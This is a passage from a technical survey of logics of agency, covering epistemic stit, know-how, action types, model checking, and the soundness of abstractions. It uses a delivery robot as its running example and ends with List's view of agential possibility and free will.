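Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's definitions are looser than earlier ones on two points. The logic of Lorini and colleagues requires agents to know which action they are performing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that Ethan might switch on one fail-safe without knowing whether it belongs to L or B, and that he would have no excuse in such a logic. Several other logics impose an *own-action condition*, under which an agent knows nothing about the present moment and history beyond what it knowingly brings about. Under this condition, the dispatcher could not know which battery the technician is fitting as he enters the destination, even if he knows her habits well.

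### Having an action that works and knowing which one it is

An agent is *causally* able to secure a result if one of its available actions would do so. To be *epistemically* able, it must also know which action that is. Someone facing a shuffled, face-down pack of cards is causally able to pick the queen of diamonds, because taking that card is one of their options, but they lack the epistemic ability because they do not know where the card is.

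The robot is in the same position if someone may have moved the charger overnight. Suppose its battery is low, it can turn either way, and it cannot tell whether the charger is on the left or the right. The robot knows that one of the two turns will take it to the charger, but it does not know which one, so it does not know how to reach the charger.

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, separate these claims with three operators: S for having a strategy (a choice for one step), K for knowledge and H for know-how. Their *epistemic transition systems* consist of states, an indistinguishability relation for each agent, and a rule for which states may follow from each combination of the agents' choices. An agent knows how to secure φ if the *same* choice leads to φ from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the present one.

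Let φ be "the robot is charging". The robot with a movable charger has a strategy for achieving φ and knows that it has one, but it doesn't know how to achieve φ, so Sφ and KSφ are true and Hφ is false. If the charger might also be away for repair, the robot can have a strategy without knowing that it has one, and then KSφ is false too. An agent can know how to achieve φ without knowing its own location. If the robot cannot tell which of two halls it is in, but the charger is on the left in both, it only has to turn left.

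Memory also affects know-how. Naumov and Tao give an example that fits a robot that pushes the charger to one side of the hall every evening and keeps no record of which side. In the evening, the robot can ensure that one of its turns will lead it to the charger in the morning. It cannot ensure that it will know which turn, although a robot with perfect recall could.

In this logic, an agent that knows how to do something knows that it does, and an agent that doesn't know how knows that it doesn't. These introspection principles for know-how hold for the same reason as those for knowledge. The second is doubtful for people, who often believe they know how to do something until they try.

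Some logicians object that simply combining "knows that" with "is able to" does not give a natural notion of knowing how, a criticism reported in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023). A rival approach uses a separate operator for knowing how, which relates a starting condition to a goal. Its models represent the actions available to the agent instead of which states it cannot tell apart. For the robot, the statement would be "given a low battery, it knows how to be charging".

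### Action types

The philosophers John Horty and Eric Pacuit argued in 2017 that two natural-looking translations of epistemic ability into stit both fail. The first, K◇[i stit]φ, means that the agent knows some available action secures φ. The second, ◇K[i stit]φ, means that the agent can knowingly secure φ. Duijf and colleagues explain Horty and Pacuit's argument with a bet on a coin that is lying heads or tails up, and the argument applies equally well to the charger.

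If one robot has a sensor that shows which side the charger is on and another doesn't, only the first knows how to reach the charger. But both robots know that one of the turns they can make would reach it, so K◇[i stit]φ is true of both.

The other formula, ◇K[i stit]φ, is false of both robots in Horty and Pacuit's models because their indistinguishability relation holds between whole moments. An agent can know which moment it is at, but not which of the histories through that moment it is on. Even the robot with the sensor cannot distinguish the history where it turns towards the charger from the one where it turns away, so it never knows, while turning, that it is going to the charger.

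Horty and Pacuit's solution is to distinguish *action types* from *action tokens*. A token is a particular action at a particular moment, such as this robot's left turn with the charger on the left. A type, such as "turn left", is a repeatable kind of action that may have tokens at many moments. Their *labelled stit models* give each token a type, and a new operator, [i kstit], has this truth condition:

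[i kstit]φ is true at (m, h) exactly when, at every moment agent i cannot distinguish from m, φ is true on every history where i performs the same type of action as at (m, h).

Epistemic ability then becomes ◇[i kstit]φ. If the charger is on the left, a robot with the sensor can perform "turn left" knowing that it will reach the charger. A robot without the sensor can't know this, because it can't distinguish this moment from the one where the charger is on the right and the same action type fails. The definition also requires an agent to have the same types available at any two moments that it cannot distinguish.

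Duijf and colleagues reply that types are unnecessary if the indistinguishability relation holds between pairs of a moment and a history. They convert a labelled model by changing only this relation. In the converted model, an agent cannot distinguish two pairs if and only if it could not distinguish them before and it performs the same type of action in both. When the robot with the sensor turns left towards the charger, it can distinguish that pair from every other, so it knows that it will reach the charger. The robot without the sensor cannot distinguish that pair from the one where it turns left and the charger is on the right, so it does not know this. The simple formula ◇K[i stit]φ now gives the right result for both robots.

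Their theorem covers formulas φ that do not themselves contain knowledge operators. If knowledge in the labelled model concerns whole moments, then:

- [i kstit]φ is true in the labelled model exactly when K[i stit]φ is true in the converted one.
- Kφ is true in the labelled model exactly when K□φ is true in the converted one.

The conversion thus preserves both what an agent does knowingly and what it knows about the moment itself. For labelled models in which knowledge does not concern whole moments, they prove only that [i kstit]φ implies K[i stit]φ. They conjecture that every epistemic stit model that meets the own-action condition and satisfies ◇Kφ → K◇φ can also be converted back.

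The conversion uses the labels to construct the new relation. A modeller who starts without labels must still decide that turning left towards the charger and turning left away from it are the same to the robot. This decision is like choosing what to include in a local state, and removing types from the language does not make it easier.

Duijf and colleagues argue that labels do not help with this either, because a label does not explain why two actions belong together. They also question whether agents always have the same action types available at moments they cannot distinguish. For example, someone unsure whether a window is locked may be able to open it in one of the situations they consider possible but not in the other. Their own logic has two practical advantages. A finite list of axioms captures all its valid formulas, and the logic extends easily to groups, for which nobody has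 worked out what the basic action types would be.

*Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025) connects Naumov and Tao's approach with Horty and Pacuit's by mapping both the formulas and the structures of epistemic transition systems into labelled stit. Someone who has modelled the robot as a transition system can therefore carry the model and the statements about it over to labelled stit. The paper's extended labelled stit logic can also express statements that have no equivalent in the logic of transition systems. One difference is that Naumov and Tao's language has operators for what an agent could do next, S and H, but none for what it is doing now.

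### Checking stit formulas by machine

A computer can handle such reasoning by searching for any model that makes a formula true (*satisfiability*) or by checking the formula in one given model (*model checking*). *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) lists known results showing that satisfiability is hard for stit. With more than one agent, it is NEXPTIME-complete even if the language contains nothing about time, so the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula even for a program that guesses correctly at every step. Adding "next" and "until" makes it 2EXPTIME-complete. With groups of agents, satisfiability is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly in every case.

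Model checking is often easier, but a program cannot read in a standard stit model, because such models are typically infinite. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin replace the infinite tree with a finite list of basic facts, who *controls* each fact and who is *attempting* to change it. The next state follows from three rules:

1. If an agent controls a fact and attempts to change it, the fact changes and the attempt ends.
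2. If an agent attempts to change a fact that it does not control, the attempt fails and continues.
3. Facts that nobody successfully changes stay the same.

Agents can also control, and attempt to change, what other agents attempt and who controls what. In one example, agent 1 controls a radiator and can order agent 2 to open or close a window. At the start, the radiator is off and the window is open. Agent 1 tries to turn on the radiator and to make agent 2 close the window. One step later, the radiator is on and agent 2 is attempting to close the window. After another step, the window is closed. In another example, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, which gives up his control over whether he swims to the sirens' island. He thereby sees to it that he stays on his ship.

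A list of facts, controls and attempts determines one whole history, and changing the attempts gives other histories. To check whether an agent sees to it that φ, a program keeps the agent's current successful attempts fixed, varies the rest and tests φ each time. If the list is finite, only finitely many variations matter. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but no known method is fast in every case. They call this practically feasible, though they offer a proof, not program timings.

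This compact form excludes some situations that standard stit allows, so it keeps every formula that is valid in standard stit and makes others valid too. No fact can change unless some agent changes it, so a battery that runs down by itself has to be modelled with an agent that drains it. And an agent that secures "p or q", for basic facts p and q, must secure p or secure q. If "in room A" and "at the charger" are basic facts, the model cannot represent the robot's left turn, which secures that one of them will hold at time 2 without securing either.

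Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can achieve through strategies, is easier to check. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reason about changes to the model itself, such as new rules for the agents, and proves that model checking is P-complete, so a program can do it in polynomial time. ATL would not necessarily be quicker than control and attempt for the same group of robots, because complexity depends on the size of the input. ATL models usually list every state, whereas a short list of controls and attempts can stand for a very large number of states.

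### Choosing a formalism

| Question | Formalism | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought this about, and could it have been otherwise? | Chellas and deliberative stit | Histories, moments, and each agent's choice cells |
| Did the agent do it knowingly? | Epistemic stit | The same, and which moment-history pairs each agent cannot distinguish |
| Which kind of action does the agent know will work? | Labelled stit | Histories, moments and choice cells, a type for every action, and which moments each agent cannot distinguish |
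| What can an agent or group know how to achieve next? | Epistemic transition systems | States, which of them each agent cannot distinguish, and the possible results of every combination of choices |
| Can a program check this model with many agents? | Control and attempt | Basic facts, who controls them, and who is attempting to change them |
| What would agents be able to do under different rules? | The extension of ATL | States, the transitions between them, and the proposed changes |

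An engineer who wants to be sure that the robot can always find its charger needs only a transition system, because the question is what the robot knows how to do from each state. An investigator asking why a parcel ended up in room B needs stit, because the question is what the dispatcher, the technician and the robot did on one particular history. If the dispatcher says he entered B as the destination by mistake, the investigator also needs to know what the dispatcher could distinguish when he made the entry. A log of the robot's movements would not show this, so the investigator would have to find out what was on the dispatcher's screen.

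## Relating a coarse description to a fine one

A log of the robot's movements records only places, so anyone who reasons from it is using a coarse description. Only some of their conclusions will also be true of the robot described in full detail. Which ones are true depends on how the modeller built the coarse description and on what kind of claim each conclusion is.

### Two ways to build a coarse model

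An *abstraction map* sends each state of the fine description to the coarse state that contains it. If the coarse description keeps only places, the map is

α(place, destination, battery) = place.

The robot can reach 14 fine states: four at the dock, three on the left side, one on the right side, two at the charger and two in each room. The map sends them to six places.

The modeller must also decide which coarse histories are possible. One way is to apply the map to every state of every fine history, so that h4, for example, becomes "dock, left, charger, room B". Every coarse history is then the image of a fine one.

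The other way uses single steps. The modeller merges all fine states that have the same image, and allows a step between two coarse states whenever some fine state in the first can step to some fine state in the second:

c → c′ exactly when s → s′ for some s and s′ with α(s) = c and α(s′) = c′.

Any path along these steps then counts as a coarse history.

For a single delivery, the two methods give the same result. In the merged model, the dock leads to the left or right side, the left side leads to room A or the charger, the right side leads to room B, and the charger leads to either room. These steps form four paths, which are the images of h1 to h4.

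The fine description and the merged model disagree once the robot makes two trips. Suppose the robot returns to the dock after a delivery and sets out again with the same stored destination, and its battery is high both times. In the fine description, it goes to A twice or to B twice. The merged model also allows A then B, and B then A. These last two are *spurious histories*, paths that the coarse description allows but no fine history realises. If the battery can be high or low on each trip, the merged model allows 16 two-trip paths, 8 of which are spurious.

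Each step on the path "A then B" occurs in some fine history. But the first trip starts from a dock state with destination A and the second from a dock state with destination B, and the robot never gets from one to the other. The merged state "dock" does not record which of them the robot is in.

Modellers accept this risk because steps are much easier to list than histories. If the destination is fixed and the battery may be high or low on each trip, ten trips give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 fine histories, but there are still only 14 fine states.

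### Simulation and bisimulation

Two standard relations describe how closely a coarse model follows a fine one. A relation between fine and coarse states is a *simulation* if, whenever it links a fine state s to a coarse state c:

1. s and c agree on every fact that the coarse description can express.
2. For every step s → s′ there is a step c → c′ such that the relation links s′ to c′.

It is a *bisimulation* if it also meets the reverse condition:

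3. For every step c → c′ there is a step s → s′ such that the relation links s′ to c′.

The merged model always satisfies the first two conditions, because the modeller added a coarse step for every fine one. It fails the third at the dock, where the coarse state has a step to the right side but the fine state (dock, A, high) does not.

A modeller can merge states without breaking the third condition only if those states have the same possible futures in coarse terms. Among the robot's 14 states for a single delivery, the only such pairs are the two states in room A and the two in room B, where the robot has arrived and stays put. Merging each pair leaves 12 states. If the fine description also recorded the parcel's colour, the modeller could drop the colour everywhere, since it has no effect on where the robot goes.

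### Which statements carry over

If the coarse model simulates the fine one, every fine history has a coarse counterpart. A statement that holds on all coarse histories therefore holds on all fine ones, as long as it involves only facts in the coarse description. For example, every coarse path that reaches the charger passes through the left side first, so the real robot also always passes through the left side before it reaches the charger.

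The reverse does not follow. In the two-trip example, a robot that delivers to A on its first trip also delivers to A on its second, but the merged model contains a spurious counterexample, in which the robot delivers to A only on the first trip.

Programs that check large systems handle this with *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) summarises in its survey of related work. The program starts with a coarse model that allows at least everything the fine one does. If the statement being checked holds in the coarse model, the check is finished. If the program finds a counterexample, it tests whether the fine model can reproduce it. If not, the program splits a coarse state to remove the spurious path and tries again.

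If the battery is high on both trips, splitting "dock" into "dock, bound for A" and "dock, bound for B" is enough. If the battery may be low, another spurious path remains, in which a robot bound for A charges and then arrives in room B. To remove that path, the program must also split the left side and the charger by destination.

Claims that something *could* happen need more care. The table shows whether a claim that is true in the coarse model must also be true in the fine one.

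| Claim | Coarse model from merged steps | Coarse model from images of histories | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every history satisfies φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Some history satisfies φ | no | yes | yes |
| Some history open from this particular fine state satisfies φ | no | no | yes |

The last row matters most for agency. "The robot turns right" is true on a coarse history that is not spurious, because it is the image of h3. But a robot at the dock with destination A cannot follow h3. Removing all the spurious histories therefore does not justify the claim that this particular robot could have turned right.

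### Agency at different levels of detail

The deliberative operator requires an outcome to hold in every history in a choice cell and to fail in some open history. If the first condition is met under a coarse description, it is also met under a fine one, but the same may not be true of the second, so changing the description can change the verdict on agency.

In h1, the robot is at the dock and about to turn left. Its battery is high and its destination is A. Does it see to it that it is in room A at time 3?

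| Variables kept besides place | Open histories | Choice cell for turning left | A on the whole cell? | Could it have been otherwise? | Deliberative agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and battery | h1 | {h1} | yes | no | no |
| Battery only | h1, h3 | {h1} | yes | yes, in h3 | yes |
| Neither | h1, h2, h3, h4 | {h1, h2, h4} | no, because of h4 | yes | no |
| Destination only | h1, h2 | {h1, h2} | yes | no | no |

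When the description includes both the destination and the battery level, only one history is open, so nothing could have been otherwise and the robot has no deliberative agency. If the destination is dropped, h3 becomes an alternative and the left turn still guarantees room A, so the robot sees to it that it gets there. If the battery level is dropped too, the description again covers only places. The left turn then includes h4 and no longer guarantees room A, so the agency disappears.

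Removing detail from a description can therefore create agency or eliminate it. Dropping variables can only add open histories, which makes it easier to find an alternative in which the result fails. But it can also add histories to the choice cell, which makes it harder for the result to hold throughout the cell. Deliberative agency exists only where the description is coarse enough to include at least one such alternative and fine enough to keep all of them out of the choice cell.

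The number of variables doesn't determine the verdict either, since the second and fourth rows each keep one variable but have opposite verdicts. When the description includes the destination but not the battery level, the robot turns left and reaches room A on both open histories.

The verdict also depends on the moment. If the battery is low and the description omits the destination, h2 and h4 both begin with a left turn, so the robot has no choice at the dock. It chooses at the charger, where the cells are {h2} and {h4}, and in h2 it then sees to it that it reaches room A. This leaves open whether the robot really has an alternative that appears only when the description omits a variable.

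### Granularity in logics of "brings it about"

Sergot found the same sensitivity in small two-agent examples, using a "brings it about that" operator with the same truth condition as deliberative stit. In one, agents *a* and *b* are in the same room, and the doorway to the next room is too narrow for both to go through at once. The coarse model has three outcomes: *a* goes through, *b* goes through, or neither does.

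Suppose *a* goes through. Then *a* brings it about that *b* stays, because *b* stays whenever *a* goes through and might otherwise have left. But *b* also brings it about that *b* stays, since *b* could have gone through instead. It even follows that *a* brings it about that *b* brings it about that *b* stays.

A finer model distinguishes trying to go through the doorway from succeeding. Because *a* is a little stronger or faster than *b*, if both try, either both fail or *a* gets through. If both try and *a* gets through, only *a* brings it about that *b* stays, because *b*'s attempt would have taken it through if *a* had not tried. The coarse model records only that *a* went through, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which *b* never tried.

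The finer model also makes the agents' choices independent, as stit requires. They are not independent in the coarse model, because *a* and *b* cannot both choose to go through. Sergot warns that adding detail does not always restore independence.

How a model divides events into steps can have a similar effect. Two cyclists meet on a path, and *b* always copies *a*'s swerve. If the model treats both swerves as one step, *a* and *b* each bring it about that *b* goes left. If the model puts *a*'s swerve first and *b*'s reaction second, then once *a* has gone left, *b* has only one way to continue and brings nothing about. The delivery robot with both variables in the description is in the same position as *b* in this second model.

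When an agent follows a rule, who brings about an outcome can also depend on whether the model includes histories in which the agent breaks that rule. Suppose that *b* always swerves left, and that the cyclists crash if they swerve to different sides. If the model includes only histories in which *b* follows its rule, *a* alone brings about any crash. If it also includes histories in which *b* breaks the rule, *a* and *b* bring about the crash only jointly. Sergot knows of no general principle for choosing between these models, and sees no reason to think there is a most detailed model to aim for. He finds this disturbing because people use such logics precisely to examine who brought something about.

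Causal models offer one way to constrain the choice of level. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) sets conditions under which a high-level causal model abstracts a low-level one. Intervening in the low-level model and then translating the result to the high level must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the high-level model. Every value of a high-level variable must also correspond to something at the low level. In one worked example, the high-level model meets these conditions and one of its variables counts as an agent whose utility equals its reward. The conditions can be used to check whether a given high-level model is faithful to the low-level one, but models at more than one level may meet them.

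### A robot that plans coarsely and acts finely

Roboticists need to move between levels while the robot is working. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an architecture for robots that find objects in an office building and carry them elsewhere. The robot plans with a coarse model of rooms and carries out each step with a fine model of small grid cells within the rooms.

The coarse part uses logic and general knowledge, such as that textbooks are usually in the main library. To fetch a textbook, it might plan to go to the library, pick up the book, return to the office and put the book down. The fine part works out how to do each step in turn. It uses probabilities because the robot's wheels and cameras are unreliable, and it reports the results to the coarse part.

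The designer builds the fine model from the coarse one as follows:

1. Keep the whole coarse vocabulary, including rooms, objects and actions such as "move to the kitchen".
2. Add the parts that appear on closer inspection, here the cells, and state which cell belongs to which room.
3. Add fine versions of the facts and actions that these parts affect, such as "is in cell 5" and "move to cell 5", and rewrite the rules in terms of them.
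4. Add *bridge axioms*, which derive coarse facts from fine ones. For example, a thing is in a room if it is in one of the room's cells.

The bridge axioms serve as the abstraction map. A *weak refinement* requires every fine state to match a coarse state and every coarse state to match at least one fine state. For every coarse step, the robot must also be able to get from *any* fine state that matches the start to *any* fine state that matches the end, using only actions it can execute directly and without passing through a third coarse state. For example, if the coarse model allows a move from the office to the kitchen, there must be a route within the two rooms from every office cell to every kitchen cell.

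This last condition makes coarse plans safe to chain together, because the next step can begin wherever in a room the previous step leaves the robot. The places-only model of the delivery robot would fail the condition, because no route leads from (dock, A, high) to the right side.

A *strong refinement* also accounts for what the robot can observe. The fine model includes actions that test whether something is in a cell. The record for that test is "undetermined" at first, and each test sets it to true or false. If the robot sees a cup in one cell of the kitchen, it can conclude that the cup is in the kitchen. To conclude that the cup is not in the kitchen, the robot must check every cell there or see the cup in another room.

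The designer then replaces definite outcomes with sets of possible ones and runs trials to estimate their probabilities. In an example from Sridharan and colleagues, a robot tries ten times to move to a neighbouring cell. It arrives eight times, stays where it was once and ends up in a third cell once, so the estimates are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

#### Zooming

Planning with probabilities over every cell and object would take far too long. For each coarse step, the architecture therefore *zooms* to the relevant part of the fine model. An object or place is relevant if it meets any of three conditions:

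- The action names it.
- It appears in a fact that the step changes.
- It appears in a current fact that determines whether the action is possible.

When the robot moves from the office to the kitchen, the relevant items are the robot and the two rooms. The fine model for this step contains the cells of these rooms and leaves out the cups and books. If the robot is carrying a textbook, the textbook is also relevant because its location changes with the robot's.

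Leaving out irrelevant attributes can greatly reduce the number of states, since *m* attributes with *k* possible values each give kᵐ combinations. A hundred attributes with ten values each give 10¹⁰⁰ states, but if only two are relevant there are 100. Sridharan and colleagues put the limit of the best probabilistic planners of this kind at a few hundred states.

Zooming is itself a form of abstraction, and Sridharan and colleagues require it to preserve paths. Every path in the zoomed model must correspond to a path in the full fine model. Conversely, every path in the full model that uses the zoomed model's actions and completes the step must correspond to a path in the zoomed model.

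Information is also lost when results pass from the fine part back to the coarse part. If the fine part assigns a statement a high enough probability, for example above 0.9, the coarse part treats it as certain. Sridharan and colleagues note that the chance of at least one error is then 1 minus the product of the probabilities. For three independent statements with a probability of 0.9 each, this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The coarse part can correct some of these errors by withdrawing earlier conclusions when new observations contradict them.

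#### The trials

Sridharan and colleagues compared the architecture with a purely probabilistic planner. They ran 15 paired trials on a wheeled robot, with the same target objects, starting position and object locations within each pair. The robot took 1.64 times as long on average with the probabilistic planner as with the architecture (p = 0.0023). In 15 paired trials with a different robot in a three-room area, it took 2.3 times as long. The team had to make the probabilistic planner hierarchical too, because a completely flat one was impractical.

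In one trial, the robot looked for a textbook in the main library, did not find it, and made a new plan to try the auxiliary library, where it found the book. The fine search of the main library showed that the coarse assumption was wrong.

These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from having two levels, because the architecture also uses general knowledge about where things usually are. In simulations, Sridharan and colleagues gave the probabilistic planner this knowledge as probabilities, and its success rate approached the architecture's when the probabilities were accurate. However, accurate probabilities take a lot of effort to obtain and may change over time.

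*Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* adds a theory of intentions to the architecture and compares it more directly with a version without zooming, reporting better reliability and efficiency. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses the same two-level design for an agent that works in a team and handles household objects and appliances.

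### Sound and complete abstraction

Knowledge may also be incomplete at both levels. Banihashemi and colleagues allow for this in the *situation calculus*, a logic in which a history is a sequence of actions from a starting situation. They describe an agent with two theories, one high-level and one low-level. A *refinement mapping* translates each high-level action into a low-level program and each high-level fact into a low-level condition. For example, "deliver the shipment" becomes "unload it, then get a signature".

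A theory with gaps is compatible with several complete ways the world could be, called its *models*. Banihashemi and colleagues compare models using a form of bisimulation. Two models match if they agree on the high-level facts at the start, if each high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run, and if they still match afterwards. Two properties of the theories follow:

- The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction if every low-level model has a matching high-level model.
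- It is a *complete* abstraction if every high-level model has a matching low-level model.

If the abstraction is sound and the high-level theory implies that a plan will work, then the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan will work. A planner can also work out the details of each step separately, without changing earlier ones. This can shrink the search exponentially in the length of the plan.

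In one example, a shipment must go from a warehouse to a cafe. It takes route A and then either route B or route C, but priority shipments may not use route B. The high-level theory does not settle whether this shipment has priority. The low-level theory implies that it does, because the shipment is express and the mapping translates "priority" as "the weather is bad or the shipment is express".

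The plan "A then C" works at both levels. The plan "A then B" is compatible with the high-level theory, but the low-level theory rules it out. The abstraction is therefore sound but not complete. It becomes complete if the high-level theory also includes the shipment's priority and a full list of which places the routes connect.

The shipment's "A then B" and the delivery robot's "A then B" have different causes. The high-level theory includes the fact that would rule out the shipment's plan, and leaves open only whether that fact is true. A dispatcher who learned the answer could discard the plan without changing the vocabulary. The places-only model of the robot has no fact about destinations, so the modeller has to add one.

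A sound high-level theory of the robot's turn at the dock could include one extra fact, "set to turn right", which the mapping translates as "the destination is B and the battery is high". The robot can then turn right exactly when this fact is true. If the low-level theory includes the fact that the battery is low, but the high-level theory doesn't determine whether the extra fact is true, the abstraction is again sound but incomplete.

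*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) shows how to test a sound abstraction for completeness. The test combines the low-level description of the starting situation with the mapping, then "forgets" the low-level facts, leaving only the consequences that can be expressed in high-level terms. The abstraction is complete exactly when these consequences are equivalent to the high-level description of the starting situation. In the robot's case, the fact that the battery is low implies that the robot is not set to turn right. This consequence remains after forgetting, but the incomplete theory lacks it.

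#### From low-level actions to a high-level description

Banihashemi and colleagues also use the mapping to describe an agent's low-level actions in high-level terms. This can fail if one low-level action could belong to two high-level ones. They require that a completed high-level action never looks like all or part of a different one, that it cannot be extended once it is complete, and that it includes at least one low-level action. Each sequence of completed high-level actions then has only one high-level description.

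Suppose the delivery robot's high-level actions are "deliver to A" and "deliver to B". The first translates as turning left and then going to room A, either directly or by way of the charger. The second translates as either turning right and going to room B, or turning left, charging and going to room B. These translations meet the requirements, so the robot's moves have a unique description once it has arrived. After only a left turn, however, the method returns an empty description, because no delivery is complete and the turn could be the start of either one. A bystander who says at this point that "it is delivering to A" is claiming more than the mapping supports.

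#### Extensions

The original framework assumed that the agent controls the outcome of its actions. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) removes this assumption. Banihashemi and colleagues divide each action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. If the agent has a high-level plan that works however the environment reacts, and can always complete its high-level actions, then a low-level version of the plan works too. Another recent extension covers games in which several agents act at the same time.

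The requirement is stricter when the models include probabilities. Banihashemi and colleagues describe work by Vaishak Belle in which an abstraction is *exact* if every high-level statement has the same probability at both levels. If the robot's battery is high on both trips and it keeps its destination, the probability of "A then B" is 0. A merged model in which each departure from the dock goes left or right with probability 1/2 gives 1/4 instead.

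Checking an abstraction by hand is slow, but some of the work can now be automated. Banihashemi and colleagues report a method by Luo for systems with finitely many states. The method treats low-level states as indistinguishable to the high-level agent if the same high-level actions lead to them, then uses an existing program for checking statements about knowledge and time. In experiments, it verified abstractions of medium-sized planning problems in reasonable time.

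Researchers have also begun to use language models to write the high-level theories. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) applies the definitions of Banihashemi and colleagues to this task. *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard, under which an abstraction is approximately sound if it is sound for a finite set of problem instances. This is easier to test, but an abstraction that is sound for those instances may not be sound for others. Similarly, someone who tested the places-only model on single deliveries would miss its spurious histories, which appear only when two deliveries are tested in a row.

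### A checklist for trusting a coarse model

1. **State the question in the coarse vocabulary.** If it needs a fact that the abstraction map drops, such as the robot's destination, the coarse model cannot answer it.
2. **Check that every fine step has a coarse counterpart.** If the coarse model left out the step from the left side to the charger, even its claims about what always happens could be false.
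3. **If the claim is that something always happens, accept a "yes".** If the answer is "no", look for a fine history that matches the counterexample before believing it.
4. **If the claim is that something could happen, start from the actual fine state.** A route from some other state with the same image does not count.
5. **If the claim is about agency, test both parts.** Check whether the result holds on the whole choice cell and whether it could have failed, then restore each missing variable in turn to see whether either answer changes.
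6. **Test runs as long as those the question covers.** A model that is accurate for one delivery may be wrong about two.
7. **Find out which coarse facts began as probable ones.** If the answer depends on several of them, multiply their probabilities, using conditional probabilities where one depends on another.

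## Whether a choice visible only in the coarse description is a real choice

In h1, where the battery is high and the destination is A, the robot's program makes it turn left at the dock, but the places-only description still gives it two options there. Either the robot really has the option of turning right, or the option appears only because the description leaves out the destination.

Philosophers ask much the same question about people. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Incompatibilists* hold that if determinism were true, nobody would have free will, because nobody could do anything other than what they do. *Compatibilists* hold that people could still have free will. The robot is far simpler than a person, but anyone can read its fine description in full.

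### What an automaton "can" do

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program has to consider strategies it will reject, so it needs a sense of "can" that covers actions it will never take. They represented the world as a network of automata, each of whose next states depends on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one automaton can achieve, they ignored the rules that produce its output signals and treated those signals as free inputs to the rest of the network. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of those signals would do so.

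Suppose the robot's wheel controller sends either "left" or "right" to the motors. In h1 it sends "left", but a "right" signal would take the robot to the right side of the hall and on to room B. The controller can therefore get the robot to room B, even though it never will while A is in memory.

This method adds to the table a fifth history, in which a robot with destination A and a high battery turns right. Under the places-only description, the right turn in h3 counts as an option in h1 without any added history, because h1 and h3 look the same at the dock.

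The answer also depends on which part of the robot the modeller treats as the automaton. If the automaton is only the memory cell that holds the destination, its output, A or B, is free. When the battery is low, the robot turns left for either destination, so the memory cell cannot make it turn right, although the wheel controller still can.

By this definition, a thermostat can heat a house in July, but nobody would call that a choice. In later work on free will in deterministic machines, McCarthy also considered how a machine selects its action. The machine lists its options using a theory that leaves its own action open, works out the consequences of each, and takes the one it prefers, and every step can be deterministic. The delivery robot instead uses a fixed rule to convert its two stored values into a turn, without comparing options. A redesigned robot could compare both turns and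 still make the same moves, so the table of histories cannot show whether a robot considers its options.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed defining mental terms relative to an approximate theory. If "could have turned right" works the same way, it is true or false only relative to a description that leaves some details out. The philosopher Christian List has developed a view of this kind for human choices.

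### List's two-level model

In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) distinguishes what is physically possible from what is possible for an agent. In his model, a physical history h assigns a physical state h(t) to each time t. Physical determinism holds if any two histories that agree up to some time are the same history.

A function σ then maps each physical state to an *agential state*, which describes the agent in terms such as beliefs, desires and actions. Because σ is a function, two situations cannot differ in their agential states without also differing physically, a relation that philosophers call *supervenience*. But many physical states may share one agential state, which makes agential states *multiply realizable*. Possibility for the agent has this definition:

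An agent in history h could do otherwise at time t exactly when some history h′ has σ(h′(s)) = σ(h(s)) for every s ≤ t and σ(h′(s)) ≠ σ(h(s)) for some s > t.

The two histories must match at the agential level up to time t, but they may differ physically from the start. If we use places as the robot's agential states, σ is the abstraction map from the fine description to places.

| Time | Histories that match h1 so far in every detail | Histories that match h1 so far in places |
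|---|---|---|
| 0 | h1 | h1, h2, h3, h4 |
| 1 | h1 | h1, h2, h4 |
| 2 | h1 | h1 |

The robot is thus deterministic in the fine description and indeterministic in the coarse one. None of its alternatives is spurious.

Wright's *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (2022) calls this List's "bottom-up" argument and accepts that it succeeds. The argument shows that "only one future is physically possible" does not imply "only one future is possible at the agential level", as the model defines possibility there. But merging states can produce such branching in any system. In a forecaster's categories, the same kind of morning can come before rain or sunshine, and nobody concludes that the weather has a choice. List therefore needs a separate reason to take agents' alternatives seriously.

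### The appeal to theories of agency

List's "top-down" argument is meant to provide that reason. It begins with how people explain behaviour. Someone who treated a taxi driver as a heap of particles would not know where to start in predicting where the driver will go. The driver's behaviour makes sense once we assume that he has goals and beliefs and chooses routes accordingly. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists disagree about the details of such explanations, but they all treat people as agents who choose.

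These explanations are also contrastive, in that they explain why someone did one thing *rather than* another. List concludes that they presuppose more than one possible action. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them, and Wright describes List as applying the same standard to the alternative actions that theories of agency need. On this view, each level of explanation has its own notion of possibility, so whether the world is deterministic depends on the level.

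The argument supports the delivery robot's alternatives less than the model might suggest. Someone explaining the left turn in h1 by a goal would say that the robot was bound for A. To explain a trip to the charger, they would mention the low battery. A description suited to these explanations must include both the destination and the battery level, and then only one history is open at the dock. The places-only description produces alternatives by leaving out these facts, which an explanation of the robot as an agent would mention.

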